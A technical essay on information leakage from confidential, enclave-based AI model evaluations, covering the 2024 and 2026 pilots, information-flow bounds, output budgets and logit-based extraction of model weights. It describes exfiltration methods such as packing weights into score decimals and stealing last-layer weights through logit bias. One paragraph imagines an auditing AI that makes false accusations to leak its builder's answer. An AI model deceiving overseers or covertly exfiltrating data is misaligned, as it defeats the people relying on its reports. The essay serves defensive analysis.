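# Information leakage through the outputs of confidential model evaluations

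## How a confidential evaluation works and what leaves it

A confidential evaluation tests an AI model without either side seeing the other's material. The model owner, a company or a state, keeps secret the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The evaluator, which supplies the test and wants the result, keeps the questions secret. The weights and the questions go into an enclave, a part of a computer whose memory and processing even the computer's operator cannot read, and the model answers the questions there.

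The evaluator can then learn the result only if some output leaves the enclave. This output may be the model's answers, a table of scores, or just a pass or fail. Its contents depend on the weights and the questions, so anyone who receives it may be able to infer something about both. How much they can infer varies greatly with the kind of output, and the enclave does not limit it.

### The two secrets

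Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the first evaluation of this kind on a proprietary commercial model. They write that developers guard weights closely because the weights required a very large investment, are intellectual property, and could be put to dangerous uses by other people. They know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's weights unencrypted to protect a benchmark. The inference code, the software that runs the weights to produce answers, can also be a trade secret. Tinfoil (2026), a vendor of enclave-based computing, considers even the size of the weights and serving code potentially very sensitive.

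Evaluators worry that a model will be trained on their test, which would then lose its value. Outside evaluators usually send their questions through the owner's API, the interface that paying customers use, and the questions arrive on the owner's servers in plain text. Contracts and promises not to keep logs help only as far as the evaluator trusts the owner, and questions can end up in later training data by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 31 models by Xu and colleagues as strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into the training of roughly half the models. Some tests also contain hazardous information. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives secret information about bioweapons as an example of what a government's test might contain and a model owner should not see.

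### Enclaves and attestation

The protection starts with the processor, into which the manufacturer burns secret numbers. The processor derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine processor. Each time an enclave starts, the processor also makes a new key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. An operator who removed the memory modules and read them would find only encrypted data.

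Encryption doesn't protect a party that sends its secret to the wrong program, so enclaves also provide attestation, a signed proof of which software is running. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes, and the chip signs the list of hashes. Before uploading anything, each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. A party can compute the expected hashes itself if the source code is public and always builds to an identical file.

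Cloud companies sell this technology to protect a customer from the cloud company. A confidential evaluation has two customers who distrust each other. Trask and colleagues explain how the technology can serve both by using the millionaires' problem, a classic cryptography puzzle in which two people want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short program that takes in two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both people read the program and check the attestation before sending their balances. The scheme works because the program contains no secrets, so both people can read it. An evaluation is harder because the model owner's inference code usually contains secrets, and the evaluator's grading code often does too.

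### The 2024 trial

OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops PySyft, an open-source library that lets people run code on data they may not see. In 2024 it tested the procedure with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's confidential data. Each side supplied a mock version of its model or data, with the same format but invented contents, so that a researcher could write the evaluation code without access to the originals. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code, an enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it, and the results went only to the researcher who had started the job.

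Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everybody on one call. Moving the assets, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The trial is therefore more informative about how two organisations can approve a computation together than about secrecy. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, and Beers and Toner note that Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code.

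### The 2026 evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

Evaluations involving real secrets followed two years later. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google had opened one of its proprietary models to two outside evaluators in this way. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is small enough to fit on a single graphics processor. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a new auditing organisation, tested it on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. In a separate evaluation, Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) used its own private prompts to try to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined again supplied the software.

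Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in roughly these steps:

1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it one special power, that of switching the enclave off.
2. Both parties ask the enclave for its signed fingerprint and check it.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, each uploads a mock version of its model or test for the other to develop against. If the interface is a standard one, naming it is enough.
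4. Each party uploads its real material over an encrypted connection, together with its code. It may black out parts of the code.
5. Each party reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever party or parties they chose when they submitted it. It then shuts down.

The blacked-out code in the fourth step is the new element. If AVERI cannot read part of Google's inference code, it needs some other reason to believe that this part will not send the prompts to Google. Trask and colleagues observe that any program breaks down into operations too basic to be secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers. The common machine-learning libraries are open source and contain thousands of these operations, and those that only compute can be separated from those that open a network connection. A tool called syft-restrict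 checks that the redacted passages call only functions on an agreed allow-list, none of which can reach the network. The reviewer learns which functions the hidden code may use but not how the owner has combined them. An evaluator can hide its grading methods in the same way.

Google's model did not fully meet this standard. Rebuilding Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite entirely from open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so Google kept some proprietary functions, and nobody outside the company could inspect or allow-list all of the code. Google told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. Trask and colleagues admit two further weaknesses. Outsiders cannot reproduce the exact builds of the operating system inside the enclave, because each build takes private signing keys as inputs. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation report. AVERI therefore had to trust Google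 to some extent to keep its prompts private, although far less than if it had sent them through the API.

### What was released

In the diagram that accompanies the framework, the enclave sends the evaluator aggregate metrics, such as the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer. In the AVERI pilot, by contrast, AVERI held the keys to the prompts and outputs, and its staff decrypted the outputs and judged them. AVERI therefore received the text of the model's answers, a much larger release than aggregate metrics. Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

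MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI afterwards gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers. Nobody published a safety score, but the technical paper named the areas the prompts covered, including chemical and biological hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. This list also reveals something about the test, but it is harmless because AILuminate's hazard categories were already public.

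The choice between averages and full answers matters mostly to the model owner. An average rating reveals little about how a model produces its text, while a large collection of answers can be used to train a copy, which is called distillation. The technical paper gives neither the number of prompts nor the length of the answers, so an outsider cannot work out how much text AVERI received. Google probably had little to lose, because the model was small, cheap and already available to anyone through its API. It would have more reason to worry about an unreleased model.

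### Why blocking the network is not enough

The allow-list stops hidden code from opening a connection and sending data away, but it does not restrict what the approved result may encode. *Auditor in a Box: Tools for Third Party Auditing*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a similar design, makes the general point that an enclave guarantees that the agreed program runs faithfully, whatever that program does.

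An evaluator who wants to examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers might submit partly redacted analysis code that can read the weights. The allow-list would almost certainly include multiplication and addition, since every analysis needs them. With only those two functions, the code can pack a few weights into the last decimal places of a reported score. Every call stays inside the machine, the attestation is correct, and both parties have given their approval, but part of the model still leaves with the result. Trask and colleagues require that the evaluator's allow-list exclude functions that leak intellectual property, but they do not explain how to recognise one, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so for arithmetic. The leak comes from how the code combines the functions, and the redaction hides this.

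A model owner could use the same trick by having redacted inference code choose between two equally good wordings of an answer, depending on what an earlier prompt contained. In the AVERI pilot, the answers went to AVERI, which already knew the prompts, so Google would have gained information this way only if AVERI had later published the answers or quoted them in its report. When two parties approve a computation, the list of recipients therefore deserves as much attention as the code.

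Limiting the size of the release works even where inspection fails. *Auditor in a Box* suggests a final stage of simple, fixed code that releases only a yes or no. The result of each run can then carry at most one bit, whatever the earlier code does. But evaluators tend to return for more runs, so the total released can exceed one bit.

### Input privacy and output privacy

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes two easily confused kinds of protection. Input privacy means that nobody sees the secret material while a computer is working on it. Output privacy means that the people who receive the result cannot infer the secret material from it. The paper classes enclaves as a method for input privacy, along with forms of encryption that allow computation on data without decrypting it. Its methods for output privacy include differential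 privacy, which adds random noise to results to mask the contribution of any single record.

The millionaires example shows how complete input privacy can coexist with poor output privacy. Suppose one millionaire is willing to lie about her balance and knows her rival's to within a million dollars. She enters the midpoint of that range as her own balance, learns whether her rival has more or less, and so halves the range. If her rival agrees to keep playing, twenty rounds bring her to within about a dollar of the true figure, even though the enclave works perfectly each time and never shows her the balance.

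Information can also leak outside the agreed result, through side channels. These are unintended signals that reveal something about secret data, such as how long a computation takes, how much power it draws or the length of an encrypted message. Tlaie and Farrell associate such attacks with the most capable adversaries, on the level of well-funded state operations. The team behind the 2024 trial expected the problem to grow with scale, because the timing of messages between the processors in a cluster could reveal proprietary details of a model. The 2026 pilot avoided that risk by using one processor, but the team's stated next step is to use clusters of many processors.

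A covert channel is a signal that a hostile component deliberately hides in permitted behaviour or output. One reader of *Auditor in a Box* describes how it might work with an AI model that inspects a company's private records and reports violations. In the example, the model's builder wants to know whether the company uses a certain training technique. The model makes a false accusation if the company uses it and reports no violations otherwise. The accusation is overturned on appeal, but by then the builder has the answer. The reader thought that a few bits of leakage might be acceptable, and also proposed using five models from different countries with a gate that passes on only the majority's verdict. Unlike an accidental side channel, which requires only an attentive observer, a covert channel requires someone to have prepared the weights or the test code in advance.

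### Who can learn what

All of this assumes that nobody can read the enclave's memory and that its attestation is accurate. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees fail if the chip's secrets leak or if the cloud company and the chip maker collude. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports a campaign in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. A large reseller of AI services then cut off three providers, apparently including one that runs models only in enclaves. This is a reason for caution about services built on enclaves, though it does not by itself show that anyone defeated the hardware. If the hardware is sound, the three parties are in the following position.

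| Party | What it wants to learn | What it receives by agreement | What else it may observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The model's abilities, parameters or design | Answers, scores or a verdict | How long the model takes to answer |
| Model owner | The questions and the grading method | A report, a verdict or a published score | Nothing further, unless it also hosts the enclave |
| Host of the enclave | Either secret | Nothing | Running time, memory use, volume of encrypted traffic |

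The host can do more than switch the machine off. Encryption hides the contents of an upload but not, without padding, its length, so a host can estimate the size of the weights, a detail that Tinfoil regards as sensitive. In 2024 the host was Microsoft, which had no part in the evaluation. In 2026 the enclave ran on Google's cloud. Google also owned the model, and it could have observed from outside how long the enclave spent processing the evaluator's prompts.

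## Measuring and capping the information released

The number of different results an enclave can release limits how much those results can reveal. A release with M possible values carries at most log₂ M bits, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no answer. This limit holds whatever the code inside the enclave does, as with the final yes-or-no stage in the previous section.

### Counting results and guessing secrets

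The count comes from quantitative information flow, a field of computer security that measures how much a program's output reveals about its secret input. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, considers an observer who gets one try at guessing the secret. The observer's best strategy, with or without the output, is to guess the value that is most probable given what they know. Smith defines leakage as the base-2 logarithm of the chance of success with the output divided by the chance without it, so one leaked bit doubles the chance and ten bits multiply it by 1,024.

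A deterministic program leaks exactly log₂ M bits if all secrets were equally likely beforehand. In every other case log₂ M is an upper limit. This follows from Smith's formula for the observer's average chance of success after seeing the output:

average chance = sum, over all outputs, of the largest value of P(secret) × P(output given secret)

Each term in the sum is at most the observer's best chance of guessing the secret before the release, because P(secret) is at most that chance and P(output given secret) is at most 1. The sum has M terms, one for each possible output, so the release multiplies the best chance of guessing by at most M. If an evaluator had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a secret, a pass or fail result could raise it to at most two in a million.

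Earlier work had mostly measured leakage as an average reduction in uncertainty, and Smith shows that this can mislead. Two programs that handle a secret 64-bit number illustrate the problem. An all-or-nothing program prints the whole number if it is divisible by eight and otherwise prints 1. A nine-digit program always prints the last nine binary digits. By the average measure, the all-or-nothing program leaks about 8.2 bits and looks slightly safer than the nine-digit program, which leaks 9. Yet it reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while an observer of the nine-digit program has one chance in 2⁵⁵ of guessing the remaining digits. Measuring leakage by the number of possible outputs gives the all-or-nothing program about 61 bits, because it has about 2⁶¹ possible outputs. An evaluation log that is normally empty but records the contents of memory after a crash leaks information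 in the same all-or-nothing way.

### A 50-item test

For a test with 50 items, the ceiling varies enormously between the usual ways of reporting results. The last row of the table assumes that each answer is 2,000 tokens long, where tokens are the word fragments models write in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) uses an upper limit of about 17 bits per token, because a typical vocabulary has around 100,000 tokens.

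| Release | Possible values | Most bits it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 |
| Total score | 51 | 5.7 |
| Right or wrong for each item | 2⁵⁰ | 50 |
| Full answers | about 2^1,700,000 | 1.7 million |

The total score is like the tally in one of Smith's examples, an election that publishes the tally but keeps the votes secret. With k voters the tally has k + 1 possible values, so a test of 50 questions has 51 possible totals. If every pattern of right and wrong answers were equally likely, someone who knew only the total would guess the whole pattern correctly about once in 22 trillion tries on average. Some totals reveal far more than others. A total of 25 leaves 126 trillion possible patterns, while a total of 50 leaves only the pattern in which every answer is right.

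These figures hold only if the software enforces the format. A score sent as a standard 64-bit number can carry up to 64 bits, which makes it possible to hide weights in the last decimal places. A percentage with two decimals has 10,001 possible values, or 13.3 bits, although a genuine score on 50 items can take only 51 of them. The last stage of code should therefore reject anything except a whole number from 0 to 50. Error messages also count as outputs, so a test that can return pass, fail or "run failed" has three possible values, or about 1.6 bits.

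### Adding up repeated releases

A second release with M possible values can multiply the chance of guessing correctly by M again. After k releases, the factor is at most M^k, or k log₂ M bits. This limit holds even if the evaluator chooses each question based on earlier results, because the evaluator learns only the sequence of results, and k releases can produce at most M^k different sequences.

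*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applies this argument to researchers who keep checking their models against the same reserved data until the models fit its accidental features. If k bits are enough to describe all the earlier results, there are at most 2^k possible histories. If the next analysis goes wrong with probability at most β for any fixed history, then it goes wrong with probability at most 2^k × β overall, however the researchers chose their steps.

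The kind of question affects how much of the limit an observer can use. Smith compares guessing a password with finding a number by repeatedly halving the range. Each try has two possible results in both cases, but a wrong password eliminates only one candidate. Twenty guesses can therefore sort the possible passwords into only 21 groups, while 20 halvings sort the possible numbers into about a million. The dishonest millionaire in the previous section used halving to find her rival's balance.

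A budget that counts one bit for each yes-or-no answer is therefore safe but sometimes too strict. Dwork and colleagues avoid this excess strictness in SparseValidate, an algorithm that answers yes-or-no questions about reserved data. Most answers are the expected ones, so a short list of the exceptions describes the whole exchange. The same approach could work for a model that an evaluator retests often. A hundred pass-or-fail runs would normally use 100 bits. If the enclave stops all further runs after the third failure, there are at most 166,751 possible sequences of results, and the hundred runs together release no more than 17.4 bits.

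### Budgets and the size of the weights

Suppose an evaluator receives 10,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each. At 17 bits per token, the answers total 340 million bits, or about 42 megabytes. If the model's weights fill a terabyte, the evaluator would hold about 0.004% of them even if every bit carried stolen weights.

A thief could compress the weights first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that ordinary compression has to leave a model fast enough to use, whereas a thief can accept slow and expensive repairs afterwards. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters about sixteenfold, then retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of its original training data. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by only 1.6%. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might compress 160-fold, but they base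 this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals and did not show a working restored model. The terabyte model would still be about 1,500 times larger than the 42 megabytes of answers after sixteenfold compression, and about 150 times larger after 160-fold compression. The margin is smaller for small models. Weights of 10 gigabytes, compressed sixteenfold, would fit into the answers from fifteen such evaluations.

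Compression also helps the defender, because ordinary text is predictable. Rinberg and colleagues used an open model to predict the words of chatbot conversations and stored only the corrections. These took up 18% of the space needed at 17 bits per token, and 9% after they tuned the model to the topic. An enclave could compress all answers the same way and count the compressed length against the budget, which would reduce the 42 megabytes to about 4. Hidden data would still be counted in full, because it would make the text harder to predict and the compressed file longer.

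The idea of protecting weights by limiting outgoing data began with commercial services. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 LessWrong post, proposed it for AI companies' data centres. In the discussion of the post, defenders of the proposal thought a company's total output to customers was reasonably likely to be similar in size to its best model's weights, which would make a tight limit hard to set. A confidential evaluation needs far less output, so it can have a much tighter limit.

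Companies have since adopted the method. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes controls that restrict the rate of outgoing traffic and block suspicious flows. The company expects eventually to set the rate so low that a thief could hardly finish before being detected. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims for security that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. It calls for hardware that physically limits the flow out of the area holding the weights, so that the limit works even if nobody notices the attempt. The standard assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and the specific thresholds are still open.

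Because an evaluation has a definite end, the parties can cap the total amount of data released as well as the speed. A speed limit suits a service that runs indefinitely, but it gives weak protection if the connection stays open long enough. At 9,600 bits per second, the 42 megabytes of answers would take about ten hours to leave the enclave, and a terabyte of weights, compressed sixteenfold, would take twenty months.

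### Transferring an ability in a few bits

A cap that makes copying the weights impossible may still let the recipient gain an ability, because it may already have most of what it needs. Rinberg and colleagues tested how much ten bits could improve a model's answers. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, attempted a problem and then asked ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The larger Claude Opus answered them, and Haiku revised its solution. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially could not, this corrected 23% to 72% of Haiku's answers on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

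Haiku achieved most of this improvement without Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it corrected 19% of the failed problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics exercises, compared with 23% when Opus answered. The 72% result came from only 12 problems, and Haiku alone reached 67% on those. On competition mathematics, Haiku did better without Opus. The researchers had also given Opus the correct solutions to consult. The ten bits helped with one problem at a time and left Haiku no better at the next, so the experiment is weak evidence that a budget of a few bits would allow a lasting ability to leak.

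In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) produced a lasting change in a model with a tiny message. They trained an open model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but allowed only 13 numbers to change. Fixed matrices turn these numbers into adjustments throughout the model. The model's score on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits, so 37 total scores from a 50-item test would be enough to encode them.

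The recipient would also need the original model and the fixed matrices, and the small size depends on the training method. When the model learned by imitating written solutions instead, 13 numbers brought it only to 83%. Morris and colleagues also note that the model may have seen similar exercises in its original training, in which case the update mainly drew out an existing ability. In a separate experiment with harder material, 13 numbers raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40% to 50%, while retraining all 7 billion parameters raised it to 55%. This is an extreme case, since a proprietary model trained from scratch differs from a public one by far more than a few bytes. But if an owner has made a small, valuable change to a public model, a very small release could contain that secret. The 42 megabytes of full answers is also enough text to train on, so preventing distillation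 requires defences other than a cap based on the size of the weights.

### Query limits and output budgets

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, describe how parties could agree in advance on a model, its prompt and the outputs it may give, for example only the words "first" and "second" or a number from 1 to 10. A separate filter, possibly in its own enclave, checks each output against a formal description of what is permitted. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds the rule that every outgoing message must match an incoming request, so that nothing inside can initiate a transfer of data. Its main proposal, checking that the answers came from the model, would further limit how much data the answers could hide.

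A query limit caps the number of questions, while an output budget caps the total bits or tokens released. Because one long answer can carry more information than a thousand yes-or-no results, a query limit caps the information released only if each answer also has a maximum length. A query limit is still worth adding to an output budget, because it restricts how often an evaluator can adjust its questions to earlier results.

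Leakage of the model weights and leakage of the test need to be counted separately. Whatever the evaluator receives counts toward the first, whatever the model owner receives counts toward the second, and a published score counts toward both. The test is by far the smaller secret. Fifty questions of 100 tokens each contain at most 85,000 bits, about 10 kilobytes, while the full answers could carry twenty times as much. The assumption that the secret is much larger than the output therefore fails for the test, and a cap chosen to protect the weights would let the entire test through. If the model owner receives any output, it has to be limited to a few bits or, at most, dozens of bits.

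Enforcing a cap across runs also requires a running total of the information released. Shumailov and colleagues want the model to retain nothing between runs, since otherwise it could collect secrets in one run and release them in another. They observe that Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors provide no mechanism for this, so operators have to use measures such as switching them off and on. But an enclave that retains nothing also loses its record of how much it has released. If the host stores the total outside the enclave, it could restore an older, lower total, allowing the enclave to release more than the cap permits. Das lists this problem of accumulation and rollback in a draft internet standard on the extraction of frontier models. Because both parties approve every run, one remedy would be for the enclave to give each of them a signed receipt with the new total. The next run would start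 only if both presented matching receipts.

Each secret needs a budget that carries over from one model version to the next. If an evaluator gives the same 50 items to five successive versions and the owner sees each total score, the test has used 28 bits of its budget, even if the versions have nothing in common. The budget for the weights depends on how the owner made the new version. A version adjusted from its predecessor shares most of its secrets, so the bits already released should count against its budget, while a version trained from scratch can start with a new one. The evaluator can also reset the test's budget by replacing the items.

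Colluding evaluators can add their allowances together. Brown and colleagues express the time that a thief needs, in days, as:

T = C / (E × N × s)

Here C is the size of the compressed weights in bits, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. A limit per account holds down E, but the thief can increase N with fake accounts. In confidential evaluations, the evaluators are few and the owner knows who they are, so the owner can set one bit budget for all of them in case they share what they receive. An evaluator can do the same with the companies it tests. If twenty companies each see a total score on the same 50 items, they jointly hold up to 113 bits about the test. The drawback of a shared budget is that one evaluator's long transcripts may leave too little for the next.

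### One important bit

Bits measure the quantity of information, not its importance. If a model owner thinks there is an even chance that a particular question is in the test, a single yes or no can settle the matter. The guessing limit allows this because one bit can double the owner's chance of being right, in this case from one half to certainty. Dwork and colleagues make the same point about personal data, noting that a short output may consist entirely of facts about one individual, whereas differential privacy restricts what any output reveals about each record.

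A limit on the information released best protects secrets that are large and hard to guess. Forty-two megabytes would barely help someone guess a terabyte of weights. But if the secret is which of twenty plausible designs a company used for its model, 4.3 bits are enough to identify it, and a single total score can reveal that much. Whether a state's model can help design a weapon is a one-bit secret, which a pass or fail result on that question is meant to disclose.

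Leaks of equal size can also differ in how useful they are. Smith compares the all-or-nothing program, which reveals a 64-bit number one time in eight, with a program that always prints everything except the last three bits. Both leak about 61 bits. An observer with several guesses would prefer the second program, which always leaves eight candidates. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program is more dangerous, because the observer knows when the program has revealed the whole number and can wait until then to act.

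The parties can deal with some of these cases by listing the individual facts that matter most to them and checking which permitted results depend on each. A total over 50 items usually depends little on any one of them. If the report also gives a score for each topic and one topic has a single item, that score fully reveals the item's result, even though it counts as only one bit of released information.

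## Recovering model parameters from output probabilities

Before producing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Some tests use these numbers as well as the text. A multiple-choice test may compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, and a calibration test checks, for example, whether answers given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. An evaluator who receives the full list of scores can work out the model's width and most of the information about its last layer.

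### Why logits reveal the last layer

The earlier layers condense the text so far into a hidden vector, a list of h numbers, where h is the width of the model. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row of h weights for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary:

logits = W × hidden vector

A typical vocabulary size, V, is around 100,000 tokens, much larger than the hidden vector's width, h. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists widths from 4,096 to 8,192 for Meta's LLaMA models. Each list of logits has V entries, but only h numbers determine it. All the lists lie in an h-dimensional subspace, much as every point on a flat sheet of paper lies in one plane of a three-dimensional room.

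For example, an evaluator can apply this to a toy model with h = 2 and four tokens, whose hidden vectors for three prompts are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5).

| Token | Secret weights | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The evaluator sees only the three columns of logits. The third is twice the first plus the second, and every further prompt would also give some combination of the first two, so h must be 2. The evaluator can read across the first two columns to get substitute weights for A, B, C and D of (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). In both these and the owner's weights, C's weights are the sum of A's and B's, and D's are twice A's minus B's. The two sets differ only by a 2 × 2 matrix. The evaluator cannot determine that matrix from the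 logits alone, because the owner could apply any invertible one to the weights and undo it in the hidden vectors without changing any logit.

The ambiguity disappears if the release also includes the hidden vectors. Token A scored 1 for the hidden vector (1, 2) and 3 for (3, 1), and only the weights (1, 0) fit both. The same calculation recovers any matrix in the model from enough pairs of its inputs and outputs, so giving an evaluator a model's internal activations may also reveal its weights.

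Real logits contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of the others. The standard tool is singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in a table of numbers and measures how much of the variation lies along each. The first h singular values are large and the rest are close to zero. In an illustrative model with h = 64 from *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026), they drop by fourteen orders of magnitude after the 64th. The decomposition also yields W, up to the unknown matrix. Most services return log probabilities instead of logits, but for any one prompt the two differ only by a constant, which is easy to remove.

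### The 2024 attacks on commercial models

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned logits for every token. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also let users set a logit bias, a number added to a chosen token's logit, and a large enough bias lifts any token into the top five. The researchers promoted four tokens at a time, compared each one's log-probability with that of the model's usual first choice, and subtracted the bias. This gave four logits per query, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 queries per prompt. OpenAI allowed them to try the attack on five models.

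| Model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of only the first two models, and after allowing for the unknown matrix, the recovered weights were nearly identical to the real ones. They recovered nothing from the layers below. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, the last layer holds about 131 million of some 7 billion parameters, less than 2%. They saw no immediate practical use for a stolen last layer, though the width is a good clue to a model's total size.

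Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 full lists of probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000, and the singular values of the resulting matrix dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the model's true width was 4,096, since designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted responses would inflate the count. From that width, they inferred that the model had around 7 billion active parameters.

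They also showed that the subspace identifies a model. A single full list of probabilities was enough to tell one training checkpoint of a small open model from the checkpoints just before and after it. In a confidential evaluation, an evaluator could use this to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one the owner later sells, but could also discover that a company or a state had built its model on somebody else's and left the last layer unchanged.

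After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) report in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that by late 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. However, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) write in *What do your logits know?* that many leading models' interfaces expose the top 20 logits.

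### Going further than the last layer

Later work has tried to narrow down the unknown matrix. Most models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, which puts all hidden vectors on a sphere and all lists of logits on an ellipsoid, or stretched sphere. Fitting the ellipsoid reveals W up to a rotation. Finlayson and colleagues calculated in 2025 that the necessary data would cost over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. They roughly extrapolated that fitting the larger model's ellipsoid would then take thousands of years on 64 processors.

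An evaluator who receives full logits as part of the agreed release would not face the first of these obstacles. Recovery needs about 8.4 million lists for a model of width 4,096, and an evaluation with 10,000 answers of 2,000 tokens produces 20 million, so the computing time would be the owner's only remaining protection.

Outputs often do not contain enough information to recover parameters below the last layer. Khilar uses a toy network to show that many different inner layers can produce exactly the same logits. In one example, the inputs never exercised 87.5% of the parameters in an inner matrix. Those parameters could change freely without affecting any output, so no analysis of the same logits could recover them.

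It may be possible to copy a model without recovering its parameters. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) tabulated the scores that open models gave to many continuations of many prompts. The tables were close to low-rank, and the width of the last layer does not explain this. The researchers could produce coherent continuations of a prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated prompts, including nonsense strings. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), they prove that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with this structure from its logits. The result is theoretical, and nobody has used it to copy a commercial model. But it is a reason not to rely on screening an evaluator's questions for suspicious subjects, since the questions need not resemble the ability the evaluator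 wants to copy.

Access to the inside of the model removes much of the protection that Khilar describes. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) attacked the feed-forward blocks that hold a large share of a model's parameters. They fed vectors of their choice into one block of a small image classifier and observed the raw output. How the output curves as the input changes depends on the weights of the block's hidden units, so measuring the output at neighbouring points reveals the directions of those weights. With 8,193 queries, they recovered the directions with an average alignment above 0.91, where 1 is perfect. With a replacement block built from these directions, the classifier matched the original's answer more than 92% of the time.

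The number of queries grows with the square of the block's input width. That width was 64 in the classifier, and by the same formula a width of 4,096 would require about 34 million queries. The attack also requires inserting vectors into the middle of the network. An evaluator can do this if their code edits activations to see how behaviour changes, but not if they submit only text.

### How much more probabilities release than text

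In a model of width h = 4,096, each list of logits is computed from h numbers, which take up about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each. The token that the model then writes carries at most 17 bits. Three 2,000-token answers with full logits can therefore carry about 390 million bits, more than 10,000 plain-text answers of the same length, so an output budget that permits thousands of plain-text answers would not permit three with full logits. Those three answers also contain about 6,000 lists of logits, enough to find the width and the last layer if the text is varied.

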